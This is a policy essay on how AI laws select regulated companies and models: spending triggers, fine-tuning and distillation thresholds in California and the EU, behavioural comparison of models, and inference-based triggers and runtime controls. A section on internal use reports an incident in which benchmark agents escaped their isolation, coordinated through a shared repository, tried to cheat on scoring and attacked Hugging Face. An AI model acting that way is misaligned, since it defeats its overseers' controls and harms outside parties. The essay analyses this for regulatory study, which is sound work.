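Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if it is badly run. Similarly, AI safety depends on continuous monitoring, and some risks, such as an employee sabotaging internal systems or a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm, do not come from any one model.

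Company-level rules also remove the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in its systems, and report important decisions in between, whether or not it called an update a new model.

Their sample trigger covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike a revenue trigger, it would cover a laboratory with rich investors and no sales, and counting planned spending removes the delay. It also avoids a16z's complaint about shared costs, because the law would count a company's spending without dividing it among models.

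Spending is harder to audit than revenue. The sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building a broadly capable model, and accountants could reasonably disagree about which salaries, chips and failed experiments that includes. Spending also doesn't measure how many people use the results.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries. They answer that courts can already treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They concede that they have no very good answer for how to regulate companies behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to them, but they still think the leading developers would need rules of their own.

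SB 53 is partly a company-level law, because its framework covers internal governance and security, but its trigger and most of its duties still depend on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a combined design that would go further, in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring the company's other risky activities under the law. The July version of SB 53 was closer to this design than the final version, because it also covered a large developer's smaller models.

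### The case against exempting small companies

Critics of exemptions point out that a small company can build a dangerous model. The working group uses DeepSeek as an example, and Newsom made the same point about small, specialized models in his veto message. California's legislature also accepted it, finding in SB 53 that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

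Supporters of exemptions can reply that rules cost money to follow whatever the danger, and that a startup that spends its money on lawyers may never build anything. This argument is strong for expensive duties such as annual audits but much weaker for cheap ones, because a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford to report that its model escaped control and injured someone.

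The best response is to exempt small companies from particular duties according to what each duty costs. SB 53 does this reasonably well above its compute threshold, where low-revenue developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. It imposes neither duty for models below the threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. A frontier developer need not report a serious incident involving one of its smaller models, although the law encourages it to, and a company that has trained only smaller models is not a frontier developer.

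## Compute spent on fine-tuning and modifying a model

Most companies that build on AI never train a large model. They take an existing one and train it further on their own data, for example to draft contracts or summarise medical notes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls these companies downstream developers and the company that trained the original model the upstream developer. It reports that the Hugging Face platform alone hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seem to be modified versions of others.

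A law that counts only the original training run leaves unclear who is responsible for a modified version. The upstream developer may have tested its model carefully, but the modified version may be able to do more. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards at little cost, sometimes unintentionally.

Neither the upstream developer nor the company modifying its model is well placed to deal with this alone. The modifier often knows little about how the original was built, and if it fine-tunes through an API, it never holds the parameters. The upstream developer can't predict what thousands of customers will do. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how large a change makes a new model and who is responsible for smaller changes. California and the EU have both tried to settle this using compute thresholds.

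### Three ways to count

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Under the June 2024 draft (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024), a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Under a condition legislators added later, the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million, according to the National Law Review.

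Below the threshold, the modified copy counted as a "derivative" of the original. The original developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. This meant a developer was always responsible, but sometimes for changes it might not control.

An earlier draft set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's compute. Modifiers can't calculate this without knowing the original figure, so the draft also required developers to pass on the information needed, as the blogger thezvi noted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. A fixed number removed this problem, but the cost condition would have created another. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the condition would have made no difference at first. If the price halves every two years, the same compute costs about $10.5 million in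 2026 and less than $10 million soon afterwards. From then on, the condition would have exempted a growing amount of fine-tuning.

SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training, and the total must exceed 10^26 operations. This works well when a developer improves its own model. For example, a company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier developer.

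Adding fine-tuning compute to the original training compute works less well when someone other than the original developer does the fine-tuning. If a student spends $50 fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, the total is above the threshold, but it would be unreasonable to give the student a frontier developer's duties. SB 53 appears to avoid this result because it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. On that reading, a rich company that adds 9 × 10^25 operations to somebody else's model would also avoid those duties.

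Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act does not address who is responsible after a modification. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final guidelines made explicit that this applies only to downstream companies. Any changes the original provider makes to its own model remain part of the same model.

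The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. The formula for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out of the ratio of fine-tuning compute to original training compute. In effect, the modifier passes the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

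A modifier that does not know the original compute, and can't estimate it, uses a fallback figure:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original model poses systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, for other general-purpose models

The fallback can be far stricter than the normal rule. If the original model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 for a modifier that knows this figure and about 90 times lower for one that doesn't. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources among the facts a provider must document for the authorities, but not among those it must give to companies that build on its model. Customers that modify a model can therefore take on duties because its developer kept the figure secret.

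Those duties are usually light. The new provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training data summary cover only the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one also has high-impact capabilities. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties described earlier.

### One model under all three rules

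The earlier example model, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. One company could fine-tune it with 10^24 FLOP, enough for about 0.4 trillion tokens, and another with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for about 5.4 trillion.

| Rule | Fine-tuning with 10^24 FLOP | Fine-tuning with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No duties: the original is not a covered model | No duties, for the same reason |
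| SB 53 | No duties: the total is 3.7 × 10^25 | No duties: the total is 4.9 × 10^25 |
| EU, original compute known | 2.8% of the original: not a provider | 36% of the original: provider of a model with systemic risk |
| EU, original compute unknown | Below 3.3 × 10^24: not a provider | Above 3.3 × 10^24: provider of a model with systemic risk |

The California rules cover neither modification because the original model was trained with well below 10^26 operations. For larger models, SB 1047 would have covered some modifications that the EU guidelines do not. If a company used 3.5 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26, SB 1047 would have covered the fine-tuned model, provided the work cost more than $10 million. Under the EU guidelines the company would not be a provider, because the threshold is a third of the original's training compute, or 4 × 10^25 operations.

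The EU result for the larger modification is less certain than the table suggests. The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%, so if the estimate is 1.3 × 10^25, the actual compute could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.7 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold of 1.2 × 10^25. The estimate of the original model's compute may be just as uncertain.

Several companies can also modify a model in turn without any of them becoming a provider, even if their combined compute exceeds the one-third threshold. If three unrelated companies each use 10^25 FLOP to modify the example model in turn, they increase its compute by 83% in total, but each company stays below the threshold. The guidelines do not explain how to treat successive modifications like these.

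A similar gap exists around the systemic-risk threshold. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to another developer's 8 × 10^24 FLOP model, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which would normally create the presumption of high-impact capabilities. But the modifier used only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the original developer did not make the change, so apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. The original developer would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the same work itself.

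### Whether the EU rule has changed

The Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third rule since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but these dates are probably mistakes, because its summary matches the 2025 text and mentions no new rule for modifiers.

In 2026 the AI Office also published answers to frequently asked questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, modifiers' obligations may depend on how much they change the model and who has operational control over the result. CADE reports no new threshold. Operational control may matter most for fine-tuning through an API, where the original provider keeps the parameters. The 2025 guidelines already treated control of the parameters as a possible factor in deciding who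 had modified the model.

The fallback figures could change sooner than the rule itself. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a report of an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. If the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the higher fallback figure would rise to 3.3 × 10^25. But the example model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, so a company that could not know or estimate the model's training compute would normally use the lower figure, 3.3 × 10^22. Both companies in the example would then become providers, but with only the lighter duties.

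### What a small amount of compute can achieve

The Commission based its rule on the expectation that a modification using a third of the original compute will change a model significantly. This is very plausible, but it is harder to tell how many significant changes use much less compute.

Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of ways to improve a model after training. It measured each improvement by the extra training compute needed for the same effect on a benchmark. Most techniques had the same effect as more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many had the same effect as more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. With a fivefold gain, the example model would perform as well on that benchmark as one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The modifier would have used under 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 33 times less than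 the EU threshold.

These figures are old, and some of the techniques, such as better prompting, involve no further training. More recent evidence on fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. The reinforcement learning that sharply raised R1-Zero's maths score in 2025 used only a fifth as much compute as the original pre-training. DeepSeek did this to its own model, but another company doing the same would not have become a provider under the one-third rule. It would have passed the 15% threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos propose.

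Changes that use much less compute can matter too. The Llama fine-tuning run that Appenzeller and Perault priced at under $1,000 would have used less than about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP at 2024 prices. Fine-tuning also made small models very persuasive in the research described earlier.

A better score in maths does not make a model dangerous, and Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused harm. There is therefore much stronger evidence that fine-tuning with little compute changes what models can do than that it has already led to serious damage. But the Commission's legal test includes a significant change in capabilities, and a gain as large as R1-Zero's surely qualifies.

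Lowering the threshold would help only with the more compute-intensive modifications. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, so a threshold of 1% of the original compute would be 1,500 times too high to include it. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover an enormous number of harmless projects. Passing a compute threshold is good evidence that a modification changed the model substantially, but staying below one does very little to rule that out.

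The Commission could respond that the one-third threshold is only indicative, and treat someone who makes a dangerous modification as a provider even if they used little compute. That would be awkward because its FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* likewise describes the threshold as relatively high and reports that the Commission expects few modifiers to pass it. A small company that relied on the FAQ would have good reason to object if the Commission treated it as a provider.

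### Distillation and New York's dropped clause

Distillation lets a developer transfer a model's abilities to a new "student" model without modifying the original. The student has its own parameters, so a rule about fine-tuning may not apply to it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The act's definition of distillation included training a smaller model on the larger model's outputs to give it similar capabilities. A&O Shearman notes that California's SB 53 does not explicitly cover distilled models. New York appears to have dropped the clause when it adopted California's approach in March 2026.

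The loss is smaller than it may seem. At 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and at half that price it buys about 1.4 × 10^25. The student in Pistillo and Villalobos's example, trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would have cost about $1.4 million in 2024, so the clause would not have covered it. The clause would have covered large students, which is still useful because a student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be very capable but remain far below 10^26 FLOP.

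When a developer distills a model, the EU guidelines require it to count the compute used to generate training data that is not public, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. If the teacher produces 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. This exemption is a sensible response to the measurement problem, but it means that a developer can train a student model on a teacher's published answers and count only the compute used for the student's own training.

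A company that distils its own model may face a stricter rule than a rival that distils that model. A provider's later work counts as part of the same model, so a small model that a company distils from its own systemic-risk model could arguably inherit that status. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundaries between models, but do not settle whether the status carries over. The answer could matter a great deal for the cheap "mini" models that reach many users.

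### Measuring changed behaviour instead

A regulator could compare the modified model's behaviour with the original's and ignore how much compute the change took. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the JRC, develops this idea. Like the study of reach, it does not represent the Commission's position.

Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, with a score for each of four broad cognitive domains. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between their scores:

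distance = |difference in domain 1| + … + |difference in domain 4|

Suppose the original model scores 4, 4, 3 and 5, and fine-tuning raises the third score to 5. The distance between the two models is the sum of the sizes of the score changes, which is 2. Raising every score by 0.5 would also give a distance of 2. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the distance exceeded a set threshold. One advantage is that successive changes in the same direction add up, so the regulator could measure the combined effect of a chain of modifications against the original.

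An alternative is to give both models the same multiple-choice questions and compare their answers one by one. The measure the study recommends, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree 90% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, CAPA is 0.75. A score of 1 means they agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. Here a low score would suggest a new model.

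The two measures can give different results. Two models may get the same share of questions right but make different mistakes, which changes CAPA but not the profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of abilities, and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions.

This argument is good for deciding whether a model has changed overall, but weaker for finding dangerous changes. If a model became expert in one hazardous area of biology, its broad profile might barely change. Comparing answers to biology questions would be more likely to reveal the difference. Ability profiles also leave out what a model is inclined to do, which Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding in future work because it matters more for systemic risk.

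Measures such as compute, cost and amount of data are quicker to check than a model's behaviour, but they are only useful if they predict it. Compute has several problems as a predictor. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small set of added parameters, which takes much less compute than retraining the whole model. Adding a skill is much harder than removing one. Quantisation, which stores parameters with less precision, can change a model's behaviour with no training compute.

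Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose experiments in which researchers would apply a common modification method in varying amounts to several models and measure how much the models' profiles changed. If compute predicted the change well, a regulator could derive a compute threshold from the results. The Commission's guidelines cite no experiment of this kind for their one-third threshold.

Behavioural tests would cost modifiers more than a compute estimate, and the study sets no threshold because that is treated as a policy choice. Testing every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face would be impractical, so a regulator would probably need a cheap first filter to decide which models to test, and compute is a poor one for the reasons above. The original model's capability may be a better filter. Williams and colleagues argue that changes to highly capable models are more likely to create unacceptable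 risks, though a weak model could also become dangerous if someone improved it enough.

### Whether to regulate the modifier at all

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. A government could put duties on modifiers directly, such as testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. It could require upstream developers to reduce the risks from modification, for example by limiting what customers can change. Or it could issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, without passing new rules.

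They recommend voluntary guidance in any case and expect that upstream duties will be necessary. They would reserve direct duties for modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level despite upstream safeguards. This seems the right order, mainly because upstream developers are few and have far more money and expertise. It also makes the placement of the compute threshold less important, since someone would be responsible for modifications below it. SB 1047's rule on derivatives did much the same.

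The drawback is that upstream developers might forbid harmless modifications to protect themselves. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes that upstream developers and modifiers share the work instead, by jointly testing the original and modified models, with simpler options for small firms. This would give modifiers more of the information they lack, but upstream developers would have to cooperate with very many customers.

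Upstream duties work best for closed models. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own API can check the training data, test the result and withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model loses nearly all of this control once people have downloaded the parameters, so its duties would have to apply before release. It could fine-tune the model itself to see what others might achieve, and use the results to decide whether to publish it.

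## The volume of inference

A popular model can use far more compute for inference than for training, but no law in the EU, California or New York uses the amount of inference to decide who has extra duties. A trigger based on inference could measure any of three quantities, which track different risks.

| Quantity | What it measures | Risk it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per answer | How long a model works on one task | Capability, since a model that works longer can solve harder problems |
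| Total volume | All the tokens a model or company processes in a period | Dependence and exposure, since an error or outage affects more people and more work |
| Copies running at once | How many separate sessions of a model are active | Speed and scale of action, since many copies can do a great deal before anyone notices |

A service that generates a trillion tokens a day could be giving a billion chatbot answers of 1,000 tokens each, or working on 100,000 research tasks of 10 million tokens each. Each research task uses 10,000 times as much compute as a chatbot answer. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, either workload would occupy about 230,000 copies all day.

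### The arithmetic

Inference skips the step that adjusts the parameters, which takes 4 of the 6 FLOP per parameter in the training formula. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, therefore needs only about 2:

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The example model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so at a trillion tokens a day it reaches 10^25 FLOP in 12.5 days. After 45 days, inference has used as much compute as training did, because the model has then processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The factor of three holds for any dense model, since the number of parameters cancels out.

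Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, makes a similar comparison for a GPT-4-level model and suggests that total inference compute overtakes pre-training compute after about 10 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. Ord leaves out the constants to keep the formula simple. Including them raises the figure to 30 billion answers, which is equivalent to 100 million people asking one question a day for 300 days.

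Real services can take longer to reach 10^25 FLOP if they use sparse models or cached input. Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, activate only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model activated 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters, it would take 125 days. Providers also cache input by storing the computation done on text that many requests repeat, such as a long set of instructions. If 80% of the dense model's daily tokens were cached input that took almost no computation to reuse, it would take about 62 days.

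Outsiders usually don't know the number of active parameters or the share of cached input. They could estimate inference compute from a company's chips instead, but a chip's FLOP per second is a poor guide to how fast it runs a model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore also compares chips by their memory and by how quickly they communicate with each other.

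Li then combined this index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026. Li found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A threshold measured in FLOP would therefore understate the growth in the work that AI systems can do.

### How much extra inference helps

A model can use more inference by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, trying a problem many times and picking the best attempt, or searching through possible next steps. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero isolates the effect of search, because the same trained network played with and without it. Ord reports an estimated rating of 3,055 without search, roughly the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. The earlier AlphaGo version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739.

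Language models may gain less from extra inference than Go programs do, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1-high scored 77% against 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest level of a maths benchmark, it scored 95% against 50%. These gains come from extra training as well as longer reasoning, so the comparison does not show how much the longer reasoning contributed. Ord's main example has a similar weakness, since OpenAI's o3 kept improving on a test from the ARC Prize while using up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, but o3 was also a better model.

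Ord cites earlier research in which ten times more inference on a task often helped as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. A rule of thumb in the middle of that range is:

effective training compute ≈ actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times more inference on each task, the rule multiplies its effective compute by about 630, to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The same research supports estimates from 10^26 to 10^28, so the rule is much too imprecise for a legal threshold.

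The gain also depends on the task. Ord expects inference to help most where a computer can check the answer, as in maths and programming, and where people need a long time to think. Many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of compute, though developers keep raising that limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. This suggests that the researchers find more inference useful, but it does not measure how much better the results are.

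Heavy inference on a few tasks is cheap. If the 400-billion-parameter model spends 10 million tokens on one answer instead of 1,000, it uses 8 × 10^18 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, that costs about $6, or somewhat more in practice because chips run below full speed. A group that asked 1,000 such questions would use 1% of the tokens a trillion-token service processes in a day. A threshold on total volume would not detect the group's use, even if one of the answers helped someone attack a power grid.

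### Ord's analysis of inference and governance

Ord considers what happens if developers put most of their additional compute into inference instead of pre-training. The later disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train is consistent with this shift, but does not show where the compute went. Ord thinks the effects depend on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or to train better models.

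If the extra inference goes to customers, fewer copies of a new model will run at first. The chips used to train a model can normally run a vast number of copies once training ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated millions. If each task needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match human experts might then cost more than the experts, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them. But if capacity kept growing by a factor of 4.6 each year, it would make up for a hundredfold increase in about three years.

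Ord also argues that heavy inference makes a model's parameters less valuable to a thief and open-weight models less dangerous, because whoever runs the model must still pay for the inference. This is a good argument about use at the scale of a commercial service, but it is much weaker for a small group with one harmful goal, which may need only a few expensive answers.

The main problem for regulators is the inference loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos list. In Ord's terms, current thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Adding inference to the threshold would not be a simple fix, because training compute is fixed for a given model, while inference depends on how people use the model.

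As a possible fix, Ord suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. By late 2026 the lower threshold would probably cover most new general-purpose models above 10^24 FLOP, since training for long reasoning has become normal, and the higher one would rarely affect which models are covered. Ord accepts that the rule would be more complicated and leave more room for argument about which models it covers.

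Developers can also use inference during training. They might let a model reason at length, train a new model to produce the same answers without the reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Within 36 hours it surpassed the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for months, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models, since it could stall early or need years of engineering.

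If it did work, a company could have a far more capable model than anyone outside knew about. Ord therefore recommends that companies disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them. The EU's count of training compute would cover some of this process, since it includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) is the most detailed study of how governments could regulate inference. It first compares the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI, all of which use training compute. None of them attaches a duty to inference. The comparison omits California's SB 53, but adding it would change little, because that law covers some internal use of models but still selects them by training compute.

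Ansari illustrates the gap with a hypothetical capability that might take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference to make up the difference. Ansari gives no data for this example. Under Ord's rule of thumb, closing a hundredfold gap would take about 700 times more inference per task, though the underlying research supports a range from 100 to 10,000 times. The example is therefore plausible for tasks that benefit from long reasoning, but it does not show that the smaller model could match every capability of the larger one.

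The study then lists twenty mechanisms that a regulator could use while a model is running. Monitoring mechanisms record what the system does, verification mechanisms help outsiders trust the record, and enforcement mechanisms limit what the system can do.

| Type | Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Count the tokens in each request | Deployable now |
| Monitoring | Infer the type of task from which parts of a sparse model are active | Near-term |
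| Monitoring | Count cached input and reasoning tokens separately | Deployable now |
| Monitoring | Record which region served a request | Deployable now |
| Monitoring | Identify the account and trace its requests | Deployable now |
| Monitoring | Measure energy and cost per request | Speculative |
| Verification | Run the model in secure hardware that certifies the code | Near-term |
| Verification | Prove cryptographically that a given model produced an output | Needs research |
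| Verification | Attach a hardware-backed certificate to each output | Needs research |
| Verification | Sign an agent's tool calls and reasoning records | Deployable now |
| Verification | Report the results of capability evaluations | Deployable now |
| Verification | Log the documents a model retrieves and cites | Deployable now |
| Verification | Let others inspect a model's reasoning | Deployable now |
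| Enforcement | License access for each customer | Deployable now |
| Enforcement | Filter outputs | Deployable now |
| Enforcement | Restrict the regions where a model runs | Deployable now |
| Enforcement | Limit the rate of requests | Deployable now |
| Enforcement | Set rules for which actions an agent may take | Deployable now |
| Enforcement | Authorise tools and isolate them from other systems | Deployable now |
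| Enforcement | Suspend or shut down a deployment | Deployable now |

Fifteen of the twenty count as deployable now, which means only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. For example, providers report the results of capability evaluations, but none signs them in a way that would reveal tampering. "Near-term" means roughly two to three years of integration work, and "needs research" means roughly five to ten years.

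Ansari based the readiness ratings on the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. This is reasonable support for the ratings, but a company can withdraw a product. OpenAI, for instance, had scheduled its evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026.

The ratings also assume that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari tests the mechanisms against four kinds of adversary (developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model), each with low, medium or high capability. No second rater checked these judgements.

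Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against users with few resources, but only three against the most capable users. None is adequate against a highly capable deployer, such as a state that runs models in its own data centres, because the deployer controls the meters, filters and logs. Seventeen are inadequate against such a deployer, while secure hardware, signed records and rate limits get a partial rating. That rating seems generous for rate limits, since a state running its own data centres can set its own limits.

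Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, though a provider's external controls, such as a separate filter or the power to close an account, may still work. The provider has none of these controls when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Ansari also considers which institutions could use the mechanisms. A national regulator would rely mainly on enforcement, counting tokens and identifying customers. Countries under a treaty would rely more on verification, because they could agree on a shared authority to check certificates. Voluntary action by companies is the weakest option. Cloud companies could operate the most controls directly.

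The study shows that a regulator could obtain some of the numbers required for a trigger. Providers already count tokens for billing, and all four report cached input separately, which solves one of the two problems with the arithmetic. No mechanism counts how many copies are running at once, although a provider could probably calculate this from its logs.

### Use inside a company

User counts and revenue do not capture a model that a company runs only for itself, however much work the model does. OpenAI's researchers, for example, increasingly use coding agents, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed how internal use can go wrong.

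METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of the attack. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran on several models, including one that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some noticed other agents' activity in a shared software repository and used the repository to create a message board.

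About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board in five days. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could generate the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring system worked. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

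These findings have limits. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. The data also lacked a small part of what the studied agents communicated. But the researchers read raw records of those agents' reasoning, which are much better evidence than a company's summary.

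Neither total volume nor the number of copies would have made the incident stand out. At 50 tokens a second each, 1,200 agents running nonstop for five days would have produced about 26 billion tokens, less than 3% of one day's output from a trillion-token service. Even tens of thousands of agents are few compared with the 230,000 copies that such a service keeps busy. But ordinary chatbot sessions do not share a goal or have tools for attacking other computers, so a useful trigger would have to count agents with those features separately.

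The EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume otherwise. Andrš notes that, according to OpenAI, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. Ansari cites Pistillo's finding that the Act applies to AI systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions. Ord had assumed in 2025 that the Act's compute threshold mattered only once a company deployed its model.

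The Act's text offers some support to both sides. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Article 2(8), however, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could plausibly rely on this exclusion for a benchmark run with an unreleased model, but its case would be much weaker if its staff used the same model every day to write code for its products.

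California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly by requiring quarterly risk summaries from large frontier developers. The duty applies however much the company uses its models, even if a model has no customers. But it covers only frontier models, and the summaries need not include the number of agents or tokens. If internal use doubles every month, it grows eightfold between reports.

### What an inference trigger would require

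A law could use all three quantities, with a light duty for each. Companies running general-purpose models above some volume would report how many tokens each model processed each month, including use by their own staff. Developers would state the most inference they allow for one task, so that regulators could ask for tests at that level. They would also notify regulators before running more than a set number of agents at once on an unreleased model, if the agents could execute code or reach other computers.

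Reporting monthly volume would take large providers little extra work, because they already count tokens for billing. A small company that hosts an open-weight model may have to start counting them, but a high threshold would exempt most of these companies.

Compute per task is harder to measure. An agent may work on one task through 10,000 short requests, and each would look like an ordinary request. The company would have to link the requests that belong to the same task, which it can do for its own agents but often not for a customer's.

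Reporting monthly token totals raises little privacy concern, because they reveal nothing about what people asked. Privacy becomes a large problem when a regulator wants to separate dangerous use from harmless use, since it would need to know what the requests were for. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance. Providers already keep some of this material to detect abuse. OpenAI, for instance, retains its monitoring logs for 30 days by default. It is unclear whether privacy law in the EU and elsewhere would let a government demand such logs routinely. The rule about internal agents avoids most of this difficulty, since the company is monitoring its own experiments.

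False alarms are the strongest objection to a volume trigger. A service that summarises 500 million emails a day at 2,000 tokens each processes a trillion tokens, as many as a very large chatbot. Counting FLOP instead of tokens reduces the problem. At that volume, an email service using a model with 8 billion parameters would take 625 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, while the 400-billion-parameter model would take 12.5 days. The law should also be limited to general-purpose models, because much AI compute is used for other systems. Epoch AI lists recommender systems, which choose what people see online, among the likely uses outside the leading laboratories.

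Any fixed threshold would also go out of date quickly. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A company whose volume grew only as fast as the capacity to run agents could go from one-twentieth of the threshold to above it in two years.

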